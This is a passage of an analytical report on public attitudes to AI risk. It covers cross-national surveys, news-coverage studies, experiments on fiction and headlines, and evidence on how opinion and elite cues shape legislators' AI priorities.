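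People in East Asia are in several respects more at ease with AI than people elsewhere. South Koreans were the least concerned of all 25 publics in Pew's 2025 survey, and the Japanese were much less concerned than Americans, Britons and Australians. Income cannot explain this, since Japan and South Korea are rich and concern tends to be higher in rich countries. The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration of research institutes, asked about particular machines in 29 countries for its 2024 round. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that the Japanese and South Koreans were consistently more comfortable than others with riding in a driverless car and with having a robot operate on them. The Chinese were also enthusiastic about AI in the Ipsos survey.

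Pew's low figures for concern in Japan and South Korea count only people who were more concerned than excited. Most people in both countries said they were equally concerned and excited. If we include them, the share with at least some concern is 83% in Japan and 77% in South Korea, compared with 88% in the United States and 82% in Germany.

Low concern about AI is not limited to East Asia either. Germans were about as concerned as the Japanese (29% and 28%), and Indians, Israelis and Nigerians were less concerned. Concern also varies within Asia: people in the Philippines were the most worried of all 29 publics about driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses. The religious version of the claim could explain this, since most Filipinos are Christian and the supposed taboo on creating life is said to come from Christianity. But it would not explain the low concern in Germany and Kenya,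 which are also mostly Christian.

Differences within countries are much larger than differences between them. Bautista and colleagues calculate that a person's country accounts for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers. Roughly speaking, two strangers from the same country are hardly more alike in their views than two from different countries. In Pew's figures, 38% of Japanese people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 14% of Japanese people under 35 and 31% of Britons under 35. Any claim that Japanese culture makes people less afraid of AI would have to explain why older Japanese people are more concerned than younger ones.

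A more basic problem is that all these questions are about feelings or ordinary uses. Someone can be happy to let a robot remove their appendix and still believe that a machine cleverer than people would escape control. The evidence supports the claim that people in Japan, South Korea and probably China are less worried about AI than Americans are, but it doesn't show that they lack the Frankenstein view.

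### Questions that come closer to the three views

The University of Wisconsin-Madison asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with several statements that touch on why AI misbehaves. It published the results in June 2026 as *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). The table groups all degrees of agreement together, and does the same for disagreement.

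| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59% | 22% | 19% |
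| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Generative AI can distinguish right and wrong | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| Generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions | 65% | 24% | 11% |

The first statement expresses the central idea of the view that AI is a tool, and more people accepted it than rejected it. It fits the bad-actors view, because if a machine only does what people tell it, any harm must come from their instructions. It fits the rule-list view equally well, because such a machine needs only the right instructions. The 42% may be somewhat too high, because Eom and colleagues gave everyone a short description of generative AI before these questions that called it "a tool".

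People were much less willing to accept what the idea implies. Only 15% agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it badly, and only 18% thought that a well-written prompt guarantees the truth. These low figures are evidence against the bad-actors and rule-list views being common, but both statements are about false answers, and 53% of the sample said that they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Someone who has watched a chatbot invent a book title knows that this can happen without misuse, but may still assume that a criminal is behind any serious harm, such as a cyberattack.

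Two statements about limits bear on the Frankenstein view. Most people agreed that AI will cross boundaries, but the statement doesn't specify which boundaries, or whether a machine or a person crosses them, so someone could agree while thinking of fake nude photographs. Far fewer people, 29%, agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, which expresses the idea of overreach much more directly. As in the earlier questionnaires about humanoid robots, this was a minority, though a large one.

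The last two rows are the strangest, because two-thirds of Americans wanted to hold generative AI responsible for its decisions but only a fifth thought it could tell right from wrong. Perhaps they blame the machine itself. More likely, many took "generative AI" to mean the companies that make it, since a chatbot can't pay a fine. A legislator who cited the 65% as support for holding either the machine or its makers responsible would be guessing at what respondents meant.

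The December 2025 British survey comes from Diffusion, a research organisation. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) uses five focus groups and 2,911 survey responses collected by YouGov. The sample included extra Black and South-East Asian respondents and extra voters from closely fought constituencies. After weighting to match the population, the sample was equivalent to 2,774 people.

Stone sorts the British public into six "mindsets", meaning groups of people with similar attitudes rather than the shared assumptions that FrameWorks Institute calls mindsets. He sorts people by how concerned and how excited they are about AI, who they think will win and lose from it, and whether they think it is moving too fast. Stone reports that the six groups predict policy views and voting better than age, class or any other single characteristic. The groups do not correspond to the three folk theories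 because the sorting does not depend on what people think causes harm. Someone who fears criminals and someone who fears runaway machines could easily be in the same group.

The survey's questions about 14 specific risks are more useful here. Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people, caused the most concern, with 51% of respondents "extremely" concerned and another 26% "very" concerned. This is a fear of misuse, since somebody has to decide to make a harmful deepfake. But it does not show that people hold the bad-actors view, because the same people were worried about many other risks. For example, a third or more were extremely concerned about nuclear risk, although they thought AI gaining control of nuclear weapons was less likely than losses of privacy or of low-paid jobs. People seem to see some catastrophes as frightening but remote, which may be why alarm about them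 in a poll does not always lead to urgency.

When Stone asked people to describe AI in their own words, they mentioned brains, machines, monsters and fakes. "Monsters" and "fakes" suggest that some Britons think of the Frankenstein view and of misuse, respectively, without prompting. But a single word is weak evidence of a theory. Someone may call AI a monster because it is big and they dislike it.

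Stone also found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. These laws would apply to companies, so supporting them is different from supporting rules for machines to follow. Someone can want such laws because they doubt that any company has given its machine the right rules.

### Fears of replacement and distrust of companies

The most common worries in these surveys have little to do with any of the three views. In the 2024 international survey, roughly six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs. Pew's 2026 round found that more people expected AI to cut jobs than to add them, and this expectation was more common in high-income than in middle-income countries (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). Americans were the third most pessimistic public, with 71% expecting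 fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). In Britain the figure was 74%, though Stone worded the question differently.

A warehouse worker who expects to lose her job to a machine thinks it will work exactly as her employer hopes. She isn't afraid that it will disobey anyone, and her case involves no criminal and no missing rule. One could stretch the Frankenstein view to cover it, since the creation displaces people, but nobody loses control of the machine.

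Distrust of companies looks more like the bad-actors view, because it also blames people. In Stone's survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class. Participants raised the same idea in all five focus groups without being prompted. When asked who would gain from AI, a participant called Mira answered, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, expected companies to make ordinary people dependent on AI and then cut corners to avoid paying salaries.

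These people suspected the makers of AI rather than the occasional bad user, which is nearly the reverse of what the FrameWorks Institute heard in its American interviews in 2020. They were worried about the ordinary, mostly legal pursuit of profit, which measures aimed at fraudsters and hackers would not address.

The belief that AI does harm because its owners gain from the harm is also a folk theory. Judging by the British figures, it may be more widespread than any of the three views. Some caution is needed because Stone also tests political messages about AI and recommends which to use, and a question about "the wealthiest households and corporations" encourages a certain answer. But the wording is less likely to explain why people in five focus groups agreed without being prompted. The idea also extends well beyond AI, as 62% of people in the same survey said that success depends more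 on being given opportunities than on hard work.

### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

All of these comparisons assume that people are answering the same question. Second Raven tested that assumption in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* On 30 October 2025, it asked 500 American adults, whose demographics matched the census, a question from the Ipsos AI Monitor about whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed that they do and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered.

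Most had been thinking of tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools, or something futuristic and unrelated to anything they used. Cheng and colleagues found a similar variety when they asked Americans for metaphors. More importantly, people differed in whose benefits and drawbacks they had considered. About two-thirds had considered only the effects on individuals, such as saving time. The other 36% had also considered the effects on society, including jobs, privacy and the power of large companies.

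| What people had considered | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society as well | 31% | 39% |

The study cannot show that what people had in mind "entirely" determined their answers, which is what Second Raven concludes. People explained themselves after answering, so some may have picked reasons to suit the answer they had already given, and those who were already worried may be more inclined to think about society. The study also didn't reproduce the Ipsos result very closely, since 41% of Americans had disagreed in the original. Second Raven is also promoting the kind of AI interview it used. Even so, a gap of 31 points between people answering the same question on the same day is too large to ignore.

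The problem is worse for the three folk theories than for general optimism. If one person pictures a chatbot and says that AI will never escape human control, and another pictures a machine that nobody has built yet and says that it will, they may not disagree. Questions about a particular use, such as driverless cars or robotic surgery, avoid much of this confusion, but they don't cover the general beliefs about machines that make up a folk theory.

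It also makes differences between countries hard to interpret. In two hypothetical countries, people might answer as they did in Second Raven's survey, where 31% of those who think about society and 62% of those who think only about individuals see more benefits than drawbacks. In the first country, 20% of people think about society when they hear "AI", perhaps because they know it mainly as a handy app, so about 56% of the population see more benefits than drawbacks (0.2 × 31 + 0.8 × 62). In the second, where newspapers often report layoffs, 80% think about society, and the share is about 37% (0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 62). A pollster would report a gap of 19 points and might attribute it to national culture, although people with the same thing in mind would give the same answers in both countries.

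## Whether fiction and news coverage produce these views

Few people have studied AI or watched anyone build it, so most must get their ideas about it elsewhere. Films and news reports are the obvious candidates. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 American poll in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. These figures show that most people have come across such stories, but not what ideas people took from them.

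### Learning a fear or recognising one

One explanation is that people learn their theory of AI from fiction. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as saying, "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking." Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons (weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision), wonders whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes Scharre and argues that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise, usually for the worse. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that the common stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the actual state of the technology.

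On the other account, the stories succeed because they fit fears people already have. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) that American science fiction also contains plenty of benign armed robots, which nobody seems to think of when worrying about real ones. If people simply absorbed what they watched, those robots should have reassured them. Readers also seem to seek out bad news about AI. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Guardian journalist said in 2023 that an article on the worst outcomes from AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. But that compares only two articles, and the gloomier one's headline, about everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second, may explain some of the difference.

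Both accounts could be partly right. Someone might go to see *The Terminator* with a vague unease about machines and come out with a definite idea of how they will rebel. But an experiment could still test the accounts against each other, because a new story should change people's minds if they learn the view from stories and make little difference if they already hold it.

### How journalists write about AI

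*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) is the oldest large study of AI news. Fast and Horvitz searched every New York Times article from 1986 to mid-2016, more than 3 million in total, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

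Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, though the share of AI articles with this concern more than tripled after the 1980s. A paragraph counted as a mention if even one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. The list had no entry for criminals misusing AI or for machines with the wrong rules, so the study did not measure how common the bad-actors and rule-list views were.

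Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in talk of losing control on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Reddit users may have picked up the idea from newspapers, but they and journalists may also both have been reacting to the same people. A 2015 Times article in the sample attributes the worry to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. A warning like theirs is an elite cue, a signal from a politician, expert or company leader that the public uses to form its opinion. Such warnings could spread the Frankenstein view even without films.

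Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was six times as many as relied on government and nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Musk was mentioned in 12% of articles. People selling a product usually describe it as a useful tool, so British readers probably often encountered the half of the bad-actors view that treats AI as a tool, whether or not they also read about criminals using it.

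Both studies are older than ChatGPT. Two newer studies by one team come closer to counting the three views. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language online news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported a harm from AI, summarise each harm and put it into one of seven categories. Its categories matched theirs for most of the 300 harms they had sorted by hand as a test.

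*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used different categories, covered 27 countries over the same period, and found 16,312 articles about harm. The model did worse this time, putting about 15% of 1,060 hand-sorted harms into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers dropped the categories it handled worst. An article could report several harms, so the shares in each study can add up to more than 100%.

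| View | Nearest category | Share of articles about harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad-actors view | Malicious actors and misuse (six countries) | 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia |
| Bad-actors view | Deception and manipulation (27 countries) | 18.5% |
| Frankenstein view | AI system safety, failures and limitations (six countries) | 21% in Israel and 20% in the United States, less elsewhere |
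| Frankenstein view | Existential risks, including loss of control (27 countries) | 7% |
| Rule-list view | None | Not counted |

Journalists in both samples wrote about misuse much more often than about runaway machines. Someone can report that a campaign used deepfakes without believing that AI is otherwise safe, so this coverage does not show that the journalists hold the bad-actors view. "Misuse" also covered different accusations. Right-wing American outlets, which reported misuse in 43% of their articles about harm, wrote of the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda". Left-wing outlets, which reported it in 36% of theirs, worried about AI spreading extremist content and far-right conspiracy theories. Readers of both could share the view that bad people make AI dangerous without agreeing on who those people are.

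The system failures category is just as mixed. Left-wing outlets wrote mainly about unreliable products. One complaint was that ChatGPT has no real moral compass and depends on crude guardrails that people can easily break, which is a criticism of the rule-list view. Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI destroying humanity or escaping control. The 27-country study found a similar but small difference. Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of right-wing articles about harm and 6.8% of left-wing ones.

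Both samples contain only English-language articles, so they provide little evidence of what most Germans or Brazilians read. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Their sample runs from November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before ChatGPT came out. They recorded who spoke about AI, which of six frames the speaker used, and whether the speaker was for or against it.

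In the news coverage that Zai and colleagues studied, business people and scientists spoke often, and journalists supplied much of the commentary. Most speakers talked about progress or economic consequences, usually in favor of AI, and ethics came up much less. The researchers put stories of Frankenstein's monster in the same frame as stories of AI as a saviour, because both exaggerate. This suits a study of exaggeration, but the results don't show how often the monster appeared. They also found that software overstated the role of politicians, because it treated people whom an article only mentioned as if they had spoken. The same mistake could affect any large automated study of who gets quoted.

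More recent coverage looks less enthusiastic in some places than in others. *Disappointment or hype?*, a 2026 analysis of three leading American dailies, describes a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or vendors. The media-monitoring company Carma classed 57% of 12,000 articles published across 37 markets in 2025 as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive.

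Carma also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets and found that in most of them, news coverage expressed more excitement about AI than the public did. So people do not simply copy the tone of what they read, though they may still learn from the news which dangers exist. Economic harms such as job losses appeared in a quarter of the articles in the 27-country study, and job losses are also among the public's most common worries. But editors know what their readers worry about, so those worries could be shaping the coverage instead.

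### Experiments with killer robots and headlines

To find out whether stories change people's views, researchers have to vary the story and keep everything else the same. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did this in a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, published in 2018, which they describe on the political science website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" increased opposition.

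Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. Since the order of the questions was random, the reminder probably did affect these fans. Their greater opposition in general is harder to interpret, because people who distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong.

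The null result is not decisive, because the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 3 or 4 percentage points in opposition. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly split, a reminder would have to shift opposition by about 9 points for such a test to detect it four times out of five. Nobody in the experiment watched a film, and both halves had already been exposed to the *Terminator* series for years, which changing the question order could not undo. Young and Carpenter have better evidence from participants' own explanations of their fears. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

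Carpenter found that Americans were no more or less likely to support a campaign against autonomous weapons when its name included "killer robots". She concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear rather than creating it. But the name did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign, so it could still have reached officials through the press.

People do respond to other changes in how a survey describes these weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rose when he described them as more necessary. Unlike a frightening name, an argument that soldiers need a weapon gives people a reason to change their minds.

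In the largest test of headlines, Hoes and Gilardi found that fear of catastrophe did not displace concern about present harms. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that style would not differ between groups. Some participants read five items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They ran three experiments in the United States, in February, May and June 2024, and also ran the second in Britain.

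The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. The last column gives the result after they corrected for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
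| AI can cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Present harms would have a big impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Present harms would have a big impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Headlines can make people think AI is more capable of causing catastrophe, but only slightly. The rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale, and Hoes and Gilardi measured it in the same survey in which people read the headlines, so it may have faded by the next day. But real readers see such headlines for years, and many small effects could add up. The drop of 0.42 in May is the best evidence that catastrophe stories distract people, but it did not recur in June.

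These results concern what people believe AI might do, not which laws they want. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the results also don't show whether such stories affect funding or regulators' attention. None of these experiments tested whether a story can make people believe that a machine with the right rules is safe, or that only bad people make AI harmful.

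### Films as a store of images

Fiction may affect what people can picture more than what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. Popular films in Hungary come mostly from Hollywood, so the students knew much the same stories as Americans do.

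The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected. For the bad future, many immediately cited *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. About a third used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" For the good future, students described better hospitals and schools but gave few details, and they had hardly any films to draw on.

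The students thought milder versions of the problems in films might be real, but when asked what they expected, they usually did not predict the events of a film. A student who says "Terminator" may only be using the most convenient name for a bad outcome. This could explain why reminding people of films has so little effect on their opinions, even though people mention them so readily in conversation. It also fits the British survey, in which far more people recognised the story of a machine uprising than mentioned any such fear unprompted, and the FrameWorks Institute interviews, in which people thought of smart devices before robot takeovers.

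Interviews with 60 educated young people in one city can't establish how common this is. They also can't show that the films caused the gap between the detailed bad futures and the vague good ones, since a revolt may be easier to describe as a story than a well-run hospital.

### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Associated Press reported that morning that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David (Boak and O'Brien, 2023; carried by Fortune, 2023). The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

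The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Two days later, Fortune wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* credits the film with inspiring the order and describes the danger of AI as what might happen "if bad actors used it extensively". Viewers could take either the Frankenstein view or the bad-actors view from the film, because the Entity acts for itself while governments compete to control it. Knowing that a politician saw a film therefore does not reveal which theory they took from it.

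Reed's remark suggests that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and Biden had heard about AI from other people. The Independent lists two meetings with his science advisers, two cabinet meetings at which he raised the subject, and several gatherings with technology leaders and advocates. His administration published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, nine months before the film came out.

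The order's content is another reason to doubt the film's influence. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, which someone alarmed by the Entity might well want. But according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), it also covered privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition, concerns that are unlikely to have come from the film.

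The anecdote is decent evidence that the president saw the film while his staff were working on AI policy, and that an aide who was there thought it had added to his concern. It may have made the order feel more urgent to him. To show that it changed the order, a historian would need sources such as drafts from before and after that weekend, or officials who remembered a particular provision changing because of the film. Reed was also talking to reporters about a new policy, and a story about the president and Tom Cruise was likely to get more attention than one about a science council.

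## Whether public views decide which risks legislators put first

Legislators have time for only a few AI risks in a session, and it is hard to be certain why they choose the ones they do. They may follow their voters, or take a cue from elites, such as a researcher's warning or a company's request. They may also react to an incident, or choose the risks that suit their party or the industries that support it. President Biden's executive order on AI presents the same difficulty, since he heard about AI from a film, science advisers and company leaders in the months before he signed it, and nobody can say for certain which of them mattered most.

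| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Voters' views | Opinion changes before legislators do, and both put the same risks first |
| Elite cues | Legislators move soon after a warning and repeat its wording, even if opinion has not changed |
| Incidents | Legislators of both parties move soon after an event and give it as their reason |
| Party or industry interest | Party and donors predict who moves, whatever the public thinks |

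The influences on legislators' priorities are hard to separate. An incident prompts warnings, journalists report both, voters start to worry, and a party sees an opportunity. Experiments can separate these influences. In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg (2024) used one to compare public concern about a problem, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics. The main experiment on AI compared fewer influences.

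### Experiments on legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists at Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only introduced the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

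In Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), expert information raised legislative offices' engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. An office counted as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Schiff and Schiff treat the two kinds of message as equally effective, which is surprising on such a technical subject. The ethical version worked as well as the economic one with legislators in both parties.

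So a story can get a legislator's attention, and folk theories often spread through stories. But a click, perhaps by an aide, is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. The percentages are also relative. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, a story would have raised that to about 13. Schiff and Schiff's examples also do not fit the three folk theories well, because the arrest of the wrong man was unintentional and none of the examples involves a machine escaping.

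Who supplies the information also matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists' expertise had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, but the same information did when it came from a legislative staffer. If this holds for AI, legislators will probably discount a company's account of which risks matter and take the same account more seriously from someone with no commercial interest.

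Campaign donations can still help people get meetings with senior congressional officials. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of the offices that these members were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. The experiment does not show that donors get the policies they want.

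### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for the public's influence on Congress in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to identify which of these discussed AI as a source of innovation, an ethical problem or a contest between countries. He then tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

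In a week when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation above normal, Congress tweeted about it roughly 22% more than usual. The reverse effect, of Congress on the public, was only about 2%. The public's apparent influence on Congress was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, but the ethics and competition results could be due to chance.

Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing Congress's attention to AI ethics. Members of Congress averaged only about two tweets a week on the subject, which is too little data to rule out a modest role. The trend over the three years supports the conclusion better. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than these Twitter users must have driven most of the change in Congress.

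People who tweet with #AI are not the electorate, and many of them probably work in technology. The public and Congress may also react to the same event in the same week. Schiff tried to address this timing problem with a second analysis, which looked at whether one group's attention came before another's. It gave similar results, with the public accounting for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention. He did not count misuse and loss of control separately, so his results cannot show whether the public influences which of the two Congress puts first.

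An issue that gets attention in tweets may not make it into law. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of early federal AI policy, reports that advocates of AI ethics had remarkable success in getting people to discuss it, but that officials mostly added it on top of the usual economic and strategic goals.

Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment with state legislators and found that most did not care about learning public opinion, and so misjudged it. This is compatible with Schiff's result, because a politician can notice that people are talking about AI without finding out what they are saying. *Bottom Up?* used 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to study state legislators' attention to political issues generally, not just AI. Legislators seem to respond both to people in their own states and to what Congress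 is debating, so they may be taking cues from national politicians.

### What legislators say about AI

Surveys of legislators are rare and small. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study asked 690 local officials mostly about adopting particular technologies, such as driverless vehicles, and their approval varied widely with the use.

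Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked state legislators broader questions in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of just under 2%. About 84 of the offices were Republican and 43 Democratic. Legislators who reply to a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

Most legislators in both parties (73% overall, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over one that they would not be too difficult to address. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. They supported a privacy law more often than any other, at 64%.

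Republican and Democratic legislators disagreed more about whom to listen to. When asked to rank seven groups, Republicans put private companies much higher than Democrats did, and the public somewhat higher. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical questions, though, both parties ranked academics second on average. These answers suggest that elite cues can influence legislators of both parties, but that cues from company leaders influence Republicans more.

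Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills through three state legislatures. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters, led by a Republican, first argued that such software could be racially biased. A Republican opponent denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' representative called the problem theoretical. The supporters then argued instead that nobody could see how the software worked. The bill lost its requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias, and it passed with support from both parties. In Colorado two years later, a bill on AI and discrimination in insurance passed on a party-line vote.

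The Idaho legislators already had views about race and courts, and those views decided which description of the risk they would accept. Nobody in these debates needed a new belief about machines. This is good evidence that party explains how legislators see an AI risk, at least when the risk resembles an older dispute. It may be weaker evidence about loss of control, which the parties had not argued over before.

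In 2023, the pollster YouGov surveyed British members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. The sample was 108 MPs, about a sixth of the House of Commons, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

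Only 6% of the MPs thought that existing regulators had the skills to deal with AI, and Verdict reports that confidence was low in both main parties. Legislators who feel that they don't understand AI, and doubt that regulators do, may adopt a folk theory, but they may equally follow an expert's warning. The MPs' worry about generated content matches the British public's later fear of deepfakes, though MPs and voters may simply have read the same news.

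The amendments to the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution are a partial substitute for a survey of its members. They show that a few members cared enough about Frankenstein and loss of control to argue over the wording, but not how the other members ranked AI's risks.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Most polls ask how worried people are about a risk, and someone can be very worried about a dozen risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose instead. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (human extinction).

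Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the participant picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Even participants who found every message alarming had to choose between them. Each participant saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which worked consistently however the researchers phrased them. Messages about weapons had a modest effect, mostly on Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

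Trippenbach and colleagues campaign for stronger action on AI risk and want to know how to mobilise people. Their result is unwelcome to campaigners who talk about extinction, so it is unlikely to be wishful thinking. But three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and choosing an answer in a survey is different from signing a petition. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs seldom connected the issue with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

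The test also does not show that people dismiss loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% say it concerns them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports an earlier survey in which 400 American voters and 120 AI experts rated 18 harmful scenarios. The voters thought such large-scale harms were more likely and more serious than the experts did. People can sincerely hold the Frankenstein view and still not call a legislator about it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country polling, people also ranked AI well below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When voters care much less about an issue than about others, legislators have more freedom to follow experts, companies or their party.

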